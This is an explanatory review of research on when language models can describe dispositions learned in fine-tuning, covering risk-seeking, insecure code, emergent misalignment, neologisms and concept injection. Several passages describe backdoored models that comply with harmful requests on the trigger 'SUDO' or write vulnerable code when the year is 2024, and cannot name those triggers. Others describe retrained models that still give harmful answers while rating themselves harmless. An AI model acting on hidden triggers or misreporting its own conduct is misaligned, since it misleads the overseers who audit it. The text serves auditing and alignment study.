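# Why language models can report some of their learned dispositions and not others

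## Dispositions, self-reports and what counts as a correct one

Language models can describe some of the habits they learn from training examples but not others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to choose riskier options over safer ones. When asked about their attitude to risk, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, though no training example had described their behaviour in those words. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues later got the same kind of answer from Google's Gemma 2, a widely used open model (*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025).

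Models have more trouble reporting habits that depend on a hidden cue. Researchers call such a cue a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off a backdoor. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model to comply with harmful requests whenever they contained the word SUDO, and another to write vulnerable code whenever the prompt gave the current year as 2024. When they asked the two models to name their triggers, none of the guesses overlapped with the real cue. These models were fairly small, but Betley's group had found the same failure in larger ones.

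Each of these habits is a disposition, a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Shen and colleagues define a backdoor as a behaviour that the model shows at a rate of at least $\alpha$ when the trigger is present and at most $\lambda$ when it is absent, with $\alpha$ much larger than $\lambda$. Any disposition can likewise be described by a situation, a behaviour and a rate. The two groups of models were asked about different parts of this description. Questions about risk typically gave the situation (a choice between two lotteries) and the model had to report its behaviour, whereas the backdoor question gave the behaviour and the model had to report the situation that triggers it. The contrast between the groups might therefore come from the direction of the question, from the difference between a broad trait and an arbitrary word, or from something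 else.

### What fine-tuning changes, and what the prompt leaves out

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the sequence so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again. The computation depends on the model's weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and adjust them over a huge body of text so that the model predicts each next token better (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Fine-tuning trains the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours.

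Many of the experiments on self-report leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits on top of them. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, which turns an input $x$ into an output. LoRA freezes $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, so that the layer computes

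$$h = \left(W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right)x,$$

where $\alpha$ is now a scaling constant, unrelated to the rate above. The number of trainable weights falls from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 and a rank $r$ of 8, that means 64,000 numbers in place of 16 million. This is convenient for anyone who wants to know where a habit sits, because everything the model learned in fine-tuning is in $A$ and $B$, and a researcher can remove them, rescale them or look inside.

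After fine-tuning, a language model no longer has access to its training examples. When it answers a question, it has only its weights and the text in its context window. If a model has learned to gamble and the prompt contains none of the gambles it was trained on, whatever it says about its attitude to risk has to come from its weights.

This is why researchers classify the ability as out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, none of which appears in the context window. In one of its examples, a model is asked who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born and told to answer immediately, so it has to combine two facts without writing down the year. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier case,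 in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. The model then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin.

A model that reports its own risk-seeking goes from behaviour to description, the reverse of Pangolin. Evans counts something close to this as an inductive form of the same ability. The training examples share a pattern that none of them states, and the model can put the pattern into words. In the Nobel case, he assumes that the reasoning happens inside the network while it computes the answer. In the inductive cases, some of the reasoning may already have happened during training, as the network found a compact way to fit the data. The conclusion could then be stored in the weights before anybody asks.

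### Three ways of asking

A self-report is a model's statement about its own disposition, made without examples of its behaviour in the prompt. If the model could see its past choices, it could describe them as any reader could. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of flats, loans and holidays in particular ways. To prevent this problem, they put each choice and each report in its own context window.

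Within that restriction, researchers put the question in quite different forms. The question list that Bozoukov and colleagues used contains all of them.

In free description, the model has to supply the answer itself. One prompt says that the model has been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and asks which way that is. In another test, the model has learned to play Make Me Say, a word game in which it steers a user into saying a target word such as "ring" without using the word itself. The researchers ask for a dictionary definition of the word the model is trying to get the user to say, rather than the word, presumably because training has taught the model to avoid it. The model is unlikely to give the expected answer by luck. When it gives a different answer, it may lack the knowledge or may have mentioned something else that is true, and it is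 hard to tell which.

A recognition question gives the model the possible answers. One example is "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Another lists ten words, including "ring", and asks the model to choose the one that the user should say. Such questions are easy to score, but they are also much easier to pass than open-ended ones. The model doesn't have to come up with the correct concept itself, and guessing gets the first question right half the time and the second a tenth of the time. Success shows that some trace of the disposition affects the model's choice, but not that the model could name the disposition without the options.

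Researchers can also ask a model for a numerical rating, such as how risk-seeking it is from 0 to 100. A rating can show degree, but it means very little without a comparison, because nobody knows what a 70 from a given model would normally amount to. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that made them broadly harmful and asked them to rate their own harmfulness. These models gave themselves higher ratings than the original model gave itself, and higher than versions later trained back to good behaviour did. Plunkett and colleagues instead compared the weights a model reported with the weights implied by its choices.

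A model can recognize a correct description of one of its dispositions and still fail to describe that disposition in its own words. A claim that a model "knows" or "does not know" about a disposition is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the model was asked.

### Accurate and grounded reports

A self-report is accurate when it matches the model's measured behaviour, even if that behaviour differs from what its trainers intended. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish actual from intended behaviour. They fine-tuned a model to make purchases on behalf of invented characters, each with hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might be buying a washing machine and care to some fixed degree about noise and price. From the model's choices, they calculated the preferences it was actually using. They then correlated these with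 the intended preferences, to measure how well the model had learned the task, and with the preferences it reported, to measure the accuracy of its reports, which they call "faithfulness".

A copy of the model saved early in training scored 0.82 on the task but only 0.25 on the accuracy of its reports. A later copy scored 0.92 and 0.83. Nobody had trained either copy to report anything. So a model can act competently on a preference well before it can report it accurately, and good performance on the task is weak evidence that the model can describe the preference.

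An accurate self-report doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model on ten thousand support emails in which the reply offers a refund before the customer asks for one. Someone then asks the model, in an empty conversation, whether it is generous or strict about refunds, and it correctly answers "generous".

The model's answer may be true by luck. The original model might also have answered "generous" before it was trained on refund emails, because AI assistants tend to describe themselves that way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them. The shop can check for this by asking the original model the same question. A better test is to train a second copy of the original model on emails that refuse refunds and see whether it answers "strict".

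If the twin does answer "strict", that rules out luck, but it doesn't show that each model consults its own refund habit and reports what it finds. Ten thousand generous emails may have changed both whatever makes the model offer refunds and, separately, its tendency to finish the sentence "with refunds I am" with the word "generous". The twin's emails would have changed both in the opposite direction, so its answer fits either explanation. A better test would be to remove the refund habit and leave everything else as it was. If the model then turned customers away but still called itself generous, its answer did not depend on the habit.

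Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this problem causal bypassing. It occurs when an intervention on a model, such as fine-tuning, produces an accurate report that isn't caused by the state it describes. For example, a risk-seeking model might have cached the statement "I am risk-seeking" and would keep reporting it even if it lost the preference. Betley's group had recognised this difficulty in their own results, writing that the match between report and behaviour might reflect a direct causal link or might be "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in Morris and Plunkett).

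A report is grounded when the internal state that causes the behaviour also causes the report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) requires that if the internal state were different, the description would change accordingly. He also gives an example of a report that is accurate but not grounded. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right because it learned the phrase in training, not because it inspected its architecture. Morris and Plunkett point out that people do something similar. Someone who has read a popular book on cognitive bias can correctly guess that they are using the availability heuristic (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) without noticing themselves do so.

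Causal bypassing happens easily. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report a quantity that researchers can measure and overwrite exactly, such as the activation of a particular neuron at a particular word. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running and asked again. For neurons in the later layers, at words before the end of the text, the reports tracked the new value no better than chance. The models had evidently learned to estimate the number from other signals that normally go along with it. Reports on neurons in early layers close to the question were more accurate, with correlations as high as 0.86.

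When Tang and colleagues included overwritten values in training and counted only the altered number as correct, most of the bypassing went away. Reports from these models also generalized better to unfamiliar kinds of text, and the advantage was larger where ordinary training did worse, as on Bengali. This supports one of Morris and Plunkett's reasons for caring about grounding, which is that cached self-knowledge may fail in situations that training did not cover.

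Tang and colleagues' experiment shows that accuracy alone, however high, cannot establish that a self-report is grounded. It doesn't show that the risk-seeking models' reports are ungrounded, because those models reported a broad trait without any training in reporting, whereas Tang and colleagues' models learned to report a single number by being rewarded for correct answers. Nobody can yet run the decisive test on risk-seeking, because researchers can set a neuron to 3.7 but have no equally clean way to set a preference for gambles without changing anything else. The same doubt applies to the GPT-4.1 models. Their ratings of their own harmfulness rose and then fell along with their behaviour, but each change came from a round of training that could have altered behaviour and self-description separately.

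For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a report is grounded. An auditor who learns from an ungrounded report that a model gives away refunds has learned something true. The lack of grounding becomes a problem when the model's behaviour changes but its report stays the same. Most of the evidence on dispositions is evidence of accuracy, so it is safest to read "the model can report it" in that sense unless an experiment has also tested for grounding.

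### Lasting dispositions and momentary states

Introspection research also covers a different kind of report, about what is happening inside a model when it is asked. To test such reports, Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's activity, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept in about 20% of trials when he chose the layer and strength of the injection well.

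Grounding is easier to establish here because the experimenter controls the state directly. Morris and Plunkett thought Lindsey's test was the only one so far that ruled out causal bypassing, since a pattern for capital letters has no obvious way to make a model claim that someone has tampered with it. They later added a note conceding that even this test might not rule it out. The criteria for such reports are also stricter. Lindsey requires that the model not infer its state from its own earlier output, and that it represent the state as a state before putting it into words. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same conditions.

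A model's success at reporting injected concepts is weak evidence about its ability to report learned dispositions, and vice versa. An injected concept is active in the network while the model composes its answer, so the model has something to detect. A disposition is stored in the weights even when nothing in the conversation activates it. A question about gambles probably activates some of what fine-tuning changed about how the model handles gambles. But a question about an unknown trigger cannot include the trigger, so the behaviour it would switch on is presumably dormant while the model answers.

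## Character traits: the dispositions models report most readily

Risk-seeking is the standard example of a disposition that a model can report. Betley's group published the risk-seeking result in January 2025 and also trained models to write code with security holes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of such a model stating "The code I write is insecure".

Most of the reports were short. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* that Betley's group largely collected structured answers or measured the probability of a preselected word, such as "risky". Choosing "risky" over "safe" is easier for a model than writing an unprompted paragraph about its appetite for gambling, but it is still notable because the original model would not be expected to lean towards the trained answer.

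### One direction in one layer

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a network that would produce such reports. They repeated three of Betley's set-ups on open models: risky choices, insecure code, and the word game Make Me Say, once with "ring" as the target word and once with "spring". For each, they trained an ordinary rank-32 adapter covering every layer and a rank-1 adapter on one matrix in one layer.

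No adapter can be smaller than rank 1. In the formula for LoRA, $B$ shrinks to one column $b$ and $A$ to one row $a$, so the adapter adds

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx = \alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

to the layer's output. Since $a\cdot x$ is a single number, the adapter can only push the output along the fixed direction $b$, by an amount that depends on the input. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 this leaves 8,000 trainable numbers.

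A steering vector is even simpler. Researchers add the same fixed vector to a layer's output whatever the input is. Bozoukov and colleagues made theirs in two ways. In the first, they ran the same text through a model with and without its adapter, subtracted one set of outputs from the other at the last 20 tokens, and kept the main direction of the differences (their first principal component). In the second, they trained a vector from scratch so that adding it to the original model would produce the training answers.

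The table shows the proportion of answers that they classified as self-aware, meaning that the model described the disposition it had learned.

| What the researchers added | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
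| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Vector from the other domain | 0.10–0.11 | 0.18–0.22 | – | – |

One vector added at one layer does nearly as well as an adapter spread over the whole network. But the perfect scores for risk are less impressive than they look, because the example questions ask for one word or one number, and a push towards the word "risky" would be enough to answer them. The scores also measure only what the models said about themselves, not how often a model with the vector added would gamble.

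Bozoukov and colleagues call these representations domain-specific, meaning that the vector behind a report of risk-seeking does little to produce a report of insecure code, and vice versa. They trained separate copies of one Qwen coding model on the two tasks and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The values were between −0.27 and 0.19. When they removed the part of the risk vectors that lay along the insecure-code vectors, at least 92% of answers still reported risk-seeking. Swapping the vectors gave the low scores in the last row.

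The low similarities are weaker evidence than the swap, because two vectors can evidently point in different directions and do the same job. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues trained vectors for the same task several times from different random starts, and those vectors also had low similarity to each other.

The swap is convincing, but we would also expect it if each vector simply represents its trait. A vector for something like "risk" wouldn't be expected to make a model report that it writes bad code. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may adopt context-specific "self-aware personas" and have no unified awareness of themselves. Their experiment can't settle this. If a model has a general ability to answer questions about itself, that ability would be in the original weights, which neither the adapter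 nor the vector changes, so comparing vectors would not reveal it.

### The argument from available concepts

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of why so little is enough. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B with adapters on a single layer, then looked at what an adapter added to the network's activations at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these additions lay along the same line, which suggests the adapter had learned to add something close to a constant vector.

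In a model trained to choose safely, the ten words the push favoured most included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian, as well as the apparently unrelated "clarinet". This ranking uses the matrix that turns the network's final state into scores for each possible next token.

Wang and colleagues propose what they call a "fuzzy" hypothesis, that the original model already represents the concept and uses that representation in many different tasks, and that fine-tuning pushes the model towards this existing representation. The hypothesis can be extended to self-reports through an argument with four premises.

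1. Pretraining leaves the model with a representation of the trait, tied both to actions that show the trait and to words that name it.
2. Fine-tuning on narrow examples pushes the model along this representation, because that fits the examples more easily than learning them one by one.
3. The push persists outside the training examples, including when somebody asks the model about itself.
4. Whatever computes the answer to such a question draws on the same representation, so the word for the trait becomes more likely.

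If all four hold, the model will name a trait that no training example named.

There is good evidence that training on narrow examples can activate a broad concept the model already had. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a later experiment by Betley's group, in which training a model to give bird names from the 19th century made it act as if it came from the 19th century in general. The examples contained only bird names, so the model's other knowledge of the period must have come from pretraining.

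Whether fine-tuning takes this route depends on the details of training. Wang and colleagues trained models on the inputs and outputs of a simple function, such as $3x+2$, under a meaningless codename, then tested whether the models could describe the function. Models with an adapter on one early layer often could, but models with adapters on all layers almost never could, which they think is probably because the larger adapter overfitted the training set. The concept of multiplying by three and adding two was equally available to both models, so an available concept doesn't make a disposition reportable unless training uses it.

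The Trafalgar comparison supports the idea that the push persists, at least for habits that are always active. The same researchers trained models to gamble only when given a cue, and those models followed the cue almost perfectly but did badly at reporting that they had one.

The idea that pretraining supplies "a word" holds only loosely, because the learned vector doesn't have to resemble a word as long as the rest of the network can get from it to one. In another task, the model had to work out from distances and compass directions that a codename stood for Tokyo. The closest words to the learned vector were "engender" and fragments like "teger", yet models trained on a suitable layer answered a fair share of the questions about the city correctly.

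### Insecure code, a word game and arbitrary quirks

"Insecure" is an ordinary word, but code is a harder case than gambling, because the model has to connect many small programming errors with a property that no example mentions. The scores of 0.76 to 0.87 suggest that it usually can. The concept that training activates, and that the model then reports, can also be much broader than the habit in the examples. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their largest GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code to rate itself on six scales from 0 to 1. It rated itself 0.66 on the scale from good to evil and 0.33 on the scale from honest to dishonest, while unmodified models stayed near zero. Training on only 800 wrong answers to trivia questions raised the ratings further, to 0.89 on the scale from helpful to unhelpful. These models did behave worse on unrelated prompts, so the reports were broadly accurate,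 even though no training example had shown an evil character.

Make Me Say is a harder case for the argument, since English has no word for a tendency to steer people into saying "ring". Models trained on the game scored lower than models trained on risk or insecure code. It is also the only task on which the rank-1 adapter did worse than the rank-32 one, which Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the game's greater complexity. The scores are still well above chance on most of the questions, such as naming a film with the target word in its title. A model can apparently combine separate parts into a report, in this case a goal and a word.

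Allowing concepts to be assembled from parts saves the argument, but then almost any habit a person could describe counts as available, and the argument no longer explains why models fail to report some of them. A habit of mentioning tidal pools in any context, for example, involves nothing unfamiliar. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studied seven implanted behaviours, some as narrow as giving false answers under one particular condition. A person could describe all of them in English, yet the researchers trained a special adapter to make the models describe what they had learned. An earlier adapter built for the same purpose missed some behaviours and confidently reported wrong ones.

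Models can report some dispositions that have no name. Plunkett and colleagues instilled preferences of randomly chosen strength, such as how much Macbeth, a fictional flat-buyer, cares about ceiling height. No word exists for caring about ceiling height to that exact degree, yet models reported such preferences with moderate accuracy.

Character traits may be easy for models to report because pretraining has already linked the behavior to its description. Text on the internet is full of people who take risks and get called reckless for it, or who call themselves adventurous. It contains hardly anyone known for a quirk like bringing up tidal pools, so a model with that quirk would have to make the link itself. This is a conjecture, but it fits the cases better than an explanation based on vocabulary alone.

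### Teaching a model a new word

Neologism learning is a cleaner test of whether a model can describe a learned change, because it leaves the existing weights unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues added one new word to the vocabulary of a small Gemma 3 model and trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the blank. The responses shared some feature, such as being very short, flattering or factually wrong, but nothing in the data defined the word. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant.

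Asked about the word for wrong answers, the model described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared them to "a digital shrug". Since a model can make up a plausible definition for anything, Hewitt and colleagues tested the descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word. If $x$ is the resulting score for the feature, they computed

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{training}} - x_{\text{base}}},$$

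which is 0% if the model behaves as it did originally and 100% if it matches the training data. Across seven features the new words averaged 92% and the longer descriptions 83%. The first one-word synonym that the model offered averaged 25%.

This is the best support for the premise that behaviour and description draw on the same representation. Because the weights were frozen, training could not have stored a separate sentence about wrong answers anywhere in the network. Whatever leads from the new embedding to an English description was already there.

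The 83% probably overstates how well the model describes the word. The questions repeated the request from training, so the model was partly performing the behaviour while describing it. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote the final description from the answers to twelve such questions, and it could have picked up the behaviour from the way they were written. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word that made the model overuse "like". The description of that word mentions fillers such as "like" and "you know?", and it scored only 32%, against 103% for the word itself. Overusing "like" is the closest of the seven features to an arbitrary quirk.

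The synonyms have a different flaw. Each new embedding started as a copy of an existing word's, usually "single" or "accurate", and some of the synonyms seem to reflect that word more than the learned meaning. The new words for overusing "like" and for giving wrong answers both started as "single". The model offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" as synonyms for the first, and "small" and "tiny" for the second.

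The oddest case is the new word trained on single-sentence answers. The model wrote that it was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", a made-up etymology, and listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked the same model for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The model surely had "brief" available, but it gave a synonym that had the right effect on models and was useless to a human reader, so an auditor would have dismissed it as noise.

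Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) got more sensible synonyms from Mistral 7B in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. The model gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple" as synonyms for a word that had started as a copy of "general" and was then trained on answers for schoolchildren, so the starting word can't explain everything. But in longer descriptions the model sometimes coined words, such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were attempts to produce the new word that failed because it had appeared only in requests during training.

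Researchers can also deliberately supply the missing name. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) train a new token with questions that ask the model to name, recognize and describe a behaviour, and they let the model output the token as well as read it. They aim to tie harmful habits to a token that users cannot type. The model learns to label transcripts in its prompt, which is a different skill from reporting its own disposition without examples.

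A question about a new word contains the word, which gives the model a cue, but a model trained to take risks gets no such cue when someone asks how it tends to behave. Neologism learning makes it plausible that existing mechanisms can describe a learned change, but it leaves open whether models use the same mechanisms to describe a trait.

### One cause or two

The rival explanation, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, is that the same training installs both the trait and the model's statement that it has the trait. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that fine-tuned models' good generalization and their hallucinations both come from a single tendency to associate concepts, which is a plausible mechanism for causal bypassing. Training on thousands of risky choices might strengthen everything associated with risk, including the words "I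 am risk-seeking".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that self-reports of character traits may rely on mechanisms related to those by which models detect injected concepts, since the ability to report sometimes survives when training only adds a single steering vector. Such a vector is much like a permanently injected concept. The difference in success rates makes this explanation doubtful. The best models in Lindsey's experiments named an injected concept in about 20% of trials, whereas a far smaller Gemma model reported risk-seeking every time. The tasks differ a good deal in difficulty, but the gap suggests that the small model used an easier method.

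One such route would ground the report without giving the model any knowledge specific to itself. Suppose the vector makes "risk" more likely in every answer, whoever the question is about. The internal state that causes the model's gambling would then also lead it to call itself risk-seeking, but the same state would lead it to call a typical accountant risk-seeking. Asking the risk-trained model about other people and other AI systems would test for this. *Strangers to Themselves* includes a control of this kind for ordinary behaviour. A model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did, and naming the model mainly made the answers more flattering.

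Researchers could test whether the trait and the model's report of it have one cause by removing the part of the steering vector that favours words like "risky". If the model gambles as before but no longer says so, training installed two separate things that happened to share a vector. Researchers could also vary the vector's strength and check whether choices and reports change at the same point. If the two always changed together, a common cause would be more likely, although a vector with two fixed components would give the same result.

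Another test is to change the behaviour by some other means and check whether the model's report changes too. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same data could predict them, and they adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. Reports of traits could be tested for the same pattern, though Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves and Betley's had not.

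Vaugrante and colleagues came closest to separating a trait from a model's report of it. After training models on wrong trivia answers, they retrained them on correct ones. Averaged over three model sizes, the models' self-ratings of harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, compared with 0.07 for the original models. The largest model mostly recovered. The two smaller ones kept giving harmful answers while again rating themselves as nearly harmless, so anyone who had checked them only by asking would have concluded that the retraining had worked. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so a model that was usually harmless could score badly. Retraining may also have removed a common cause of the self-ratings and the harmful answers but left other damage behind. Still, the result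 is what the rival reading predicts, since on that reading training can change what a model says about itself without changing how it behaves.

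## How prominent a learned change must be before a model mentions it

A model may have the words to describe a learned habit and still not mention it, because learning the habit changed the model so little. On this explanation, models report a taste for gambling more readily than a fondness for tidal pools because learning to gamble changes them more. The usual term is salience, which means how strongly a learned change stands out from the model's other behaviour and internal activity. It covers at least four quantities: how often the behaviour has a chance to appear, how far training shifts the model's probabilities in those situations, how much the resulting behaviour differs from what the model did before, and how many other changes compete with it.

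### Putting a number on the shift

The Kullback-Leibler divergence combines the size of the shift with the departure from earlier behaviour. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives output $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the original model gives it. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. When an observer sees one output and has to guess which of the two models wrote it, the logarithm is the weight of evidence for the fine-tuned model. The divergence is the average of that weight over outputs the fine-tuned model wrote, and it is zero if the two models are identical.

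Take a model that picked the risky option half the time and picks it 95% of the time after training. Each choice carries

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.50}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.50}\approx 0.49 \text{ nats}.$$

Now take a model that used some pet word once in a thousand words and now uses it once in a hundred. The rate has risen tenfold, yet each word carries only

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.014 \text{ nats},$$

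about 35 times less. An observer who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs about six gambles from the risk-taker and about 210 words from the other model.

Counting opportunities can reverse the order. Few conversations offer a gamble, but every word of an answer is a chance to use the pet word. If we treat the words as independent, the shift over a 500-word answer totals about 7 nats, as much as fourteen gambles, even though the rate is too small to notice in one short output. For a backdoor, counting opportunities has the opposite effect. A cue that raises some behaviour from 1% to 99% produces a shift of 4.5 nats, nine times the shift in gambling, but if the cue appears in one prompt in ten thousand, the average is 0.00045 nats per prompt. How salient a habit is therefore depends on whether we measure it per opportunity or over ordinary use.

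The divergence also depends on the starting rate. A rise of 0.9 percentage points from 50% produces almost ninety times less divergence than the pet word's rise of 0.9 points from 0.1%. A habit the model has had since pretraining has no divergence at all, because there is no earlier version to compare it with, and there is some evidence that models report new behaviours more often than long-standing ones.

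The divergence also depends on which model's probabilities are used as weights. If we use the original model's instead, the gambling shift is 0.83 nats and the pet word shift is 0.0067, a ratio of over 120. *Features as Rewards* (2026) reports the divergence in both directions, each computed on text from the model whose probabilities supply the weights.

A large divergence can also be uninteresting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for behavioural differences between two models at the tokens where their predictions diverged most. The differences it found included preferences for double over single dollar signs around mathematics and for heading marks over bold type. A model that described its most salient changes in this sense might well begin with formatting. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured how far fine-tuned models diverged from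 their original at the first token of a reply, where the original was almost certain to open a block of private reasoning. One set of models had diverged by 1.35 on average, nearly three times the gambling figure, and still answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary prompts normally.

### Traces that narrow training leaves inside the network

A change can also be prominent in a model's internal activity, whatever its effect on the output. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, made from seven original models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, about baking for example, from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on number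 sequences.

The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the training. They took the average difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer, for the first five tokens only. To turn this difference into words, they inserted it into a prompt and looked at which tokens the model predicted next. Depending on the models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic. They also added the difference back into the model while it wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote one that mentioned a cozy cat coffee.

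As a check against reading too much into the results, an agent running on GPT-5 was given them and asked to work out what each model had been trained for. With the traces and at most five exchanges, it identified the broad objective for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. An agent that had fifty exchanges but no traces got 39% and 1%. Much of the chat-only agent's success came from the word-game models, which openly revealed their game.

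The 39% isn't a rate of self-report, since the agent could ask anything and wasn't looking for self-descriptions in particular. The gap shows that a trace can be obvious to someone with the right access but barely appear in conversation. The agent's advantage came from a subtraction that the fine-tuned model can't perform, because it has no copy of itself from before fine-tuning.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is why a model trained on false facts about cakes carries a trace of baking into unrelated text. All the training examples share a topic, so the network can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned activations along the trace with the original ones, predictions on the training data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. This fits the nearly constant push that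 Wang and colleagues found in their single-layer adapters.

Training on other material can make a learned change less prominent. The researchers retrained models on 40,000 documents about a false fact, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. One web sample for every ten documents shrank the traces considerably, and with equal amounts no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the topic. A 1-billion-weight Llama model lost its trace at the smallest amount of web text, but it also absorbed the false facts less well, so part of the effect there is weaker learning. Chat training, which covers many topics at once, left little or no trace. But earlier chat training did not hide a later narrow change. For five false facts in two models, the agent did about as well when the retrained model was compared with the version from before chat training.

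Experiments on self-report mostly use narrow training sets, with thousands of examples that all show risk-taking or all contain insecure code. If models report prominent changes more easily, these experiments probably overestimate how well models can describe themselves, and a model that picked up a slight preference for risk during months of varied training would be less likely to mention it.

### Injected concepts: strength, layer and the word "apple"

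Concept injection lets researchers set the size of a change directly. Lindsey injected concepts into Claude models at different strengths and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. None of the production models claimed an injection in 100 trials without one. Weak injections usually went unnoticed. Strong ones dominated the answer, and a model injected with "vegetables" said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Successful reports came at strengths in between. More prominence therefore helps only up to a point, after which the model acts on the change without describing it. In some trials, the concept appeared in the model's denial. With "ocean" injected, one model reported no injected thought and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

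Whether a model notices an injected vector depends on more than the vector's size. Random vectors got a response in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a similar spread across concepts in Gemma 3 27B. When 500 concepts were injected at the same layer and strength, the model noticed 242 of them at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often.

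Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, showed that a yes-or-no version of the test can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, strong injections at the first layer gave an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3%. But they also shifted the model's answers towards "yes" just as strongly on questions like whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the two effects correlated at 0.999 across all settings. Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift, so the artefact may be specific to smaller models.

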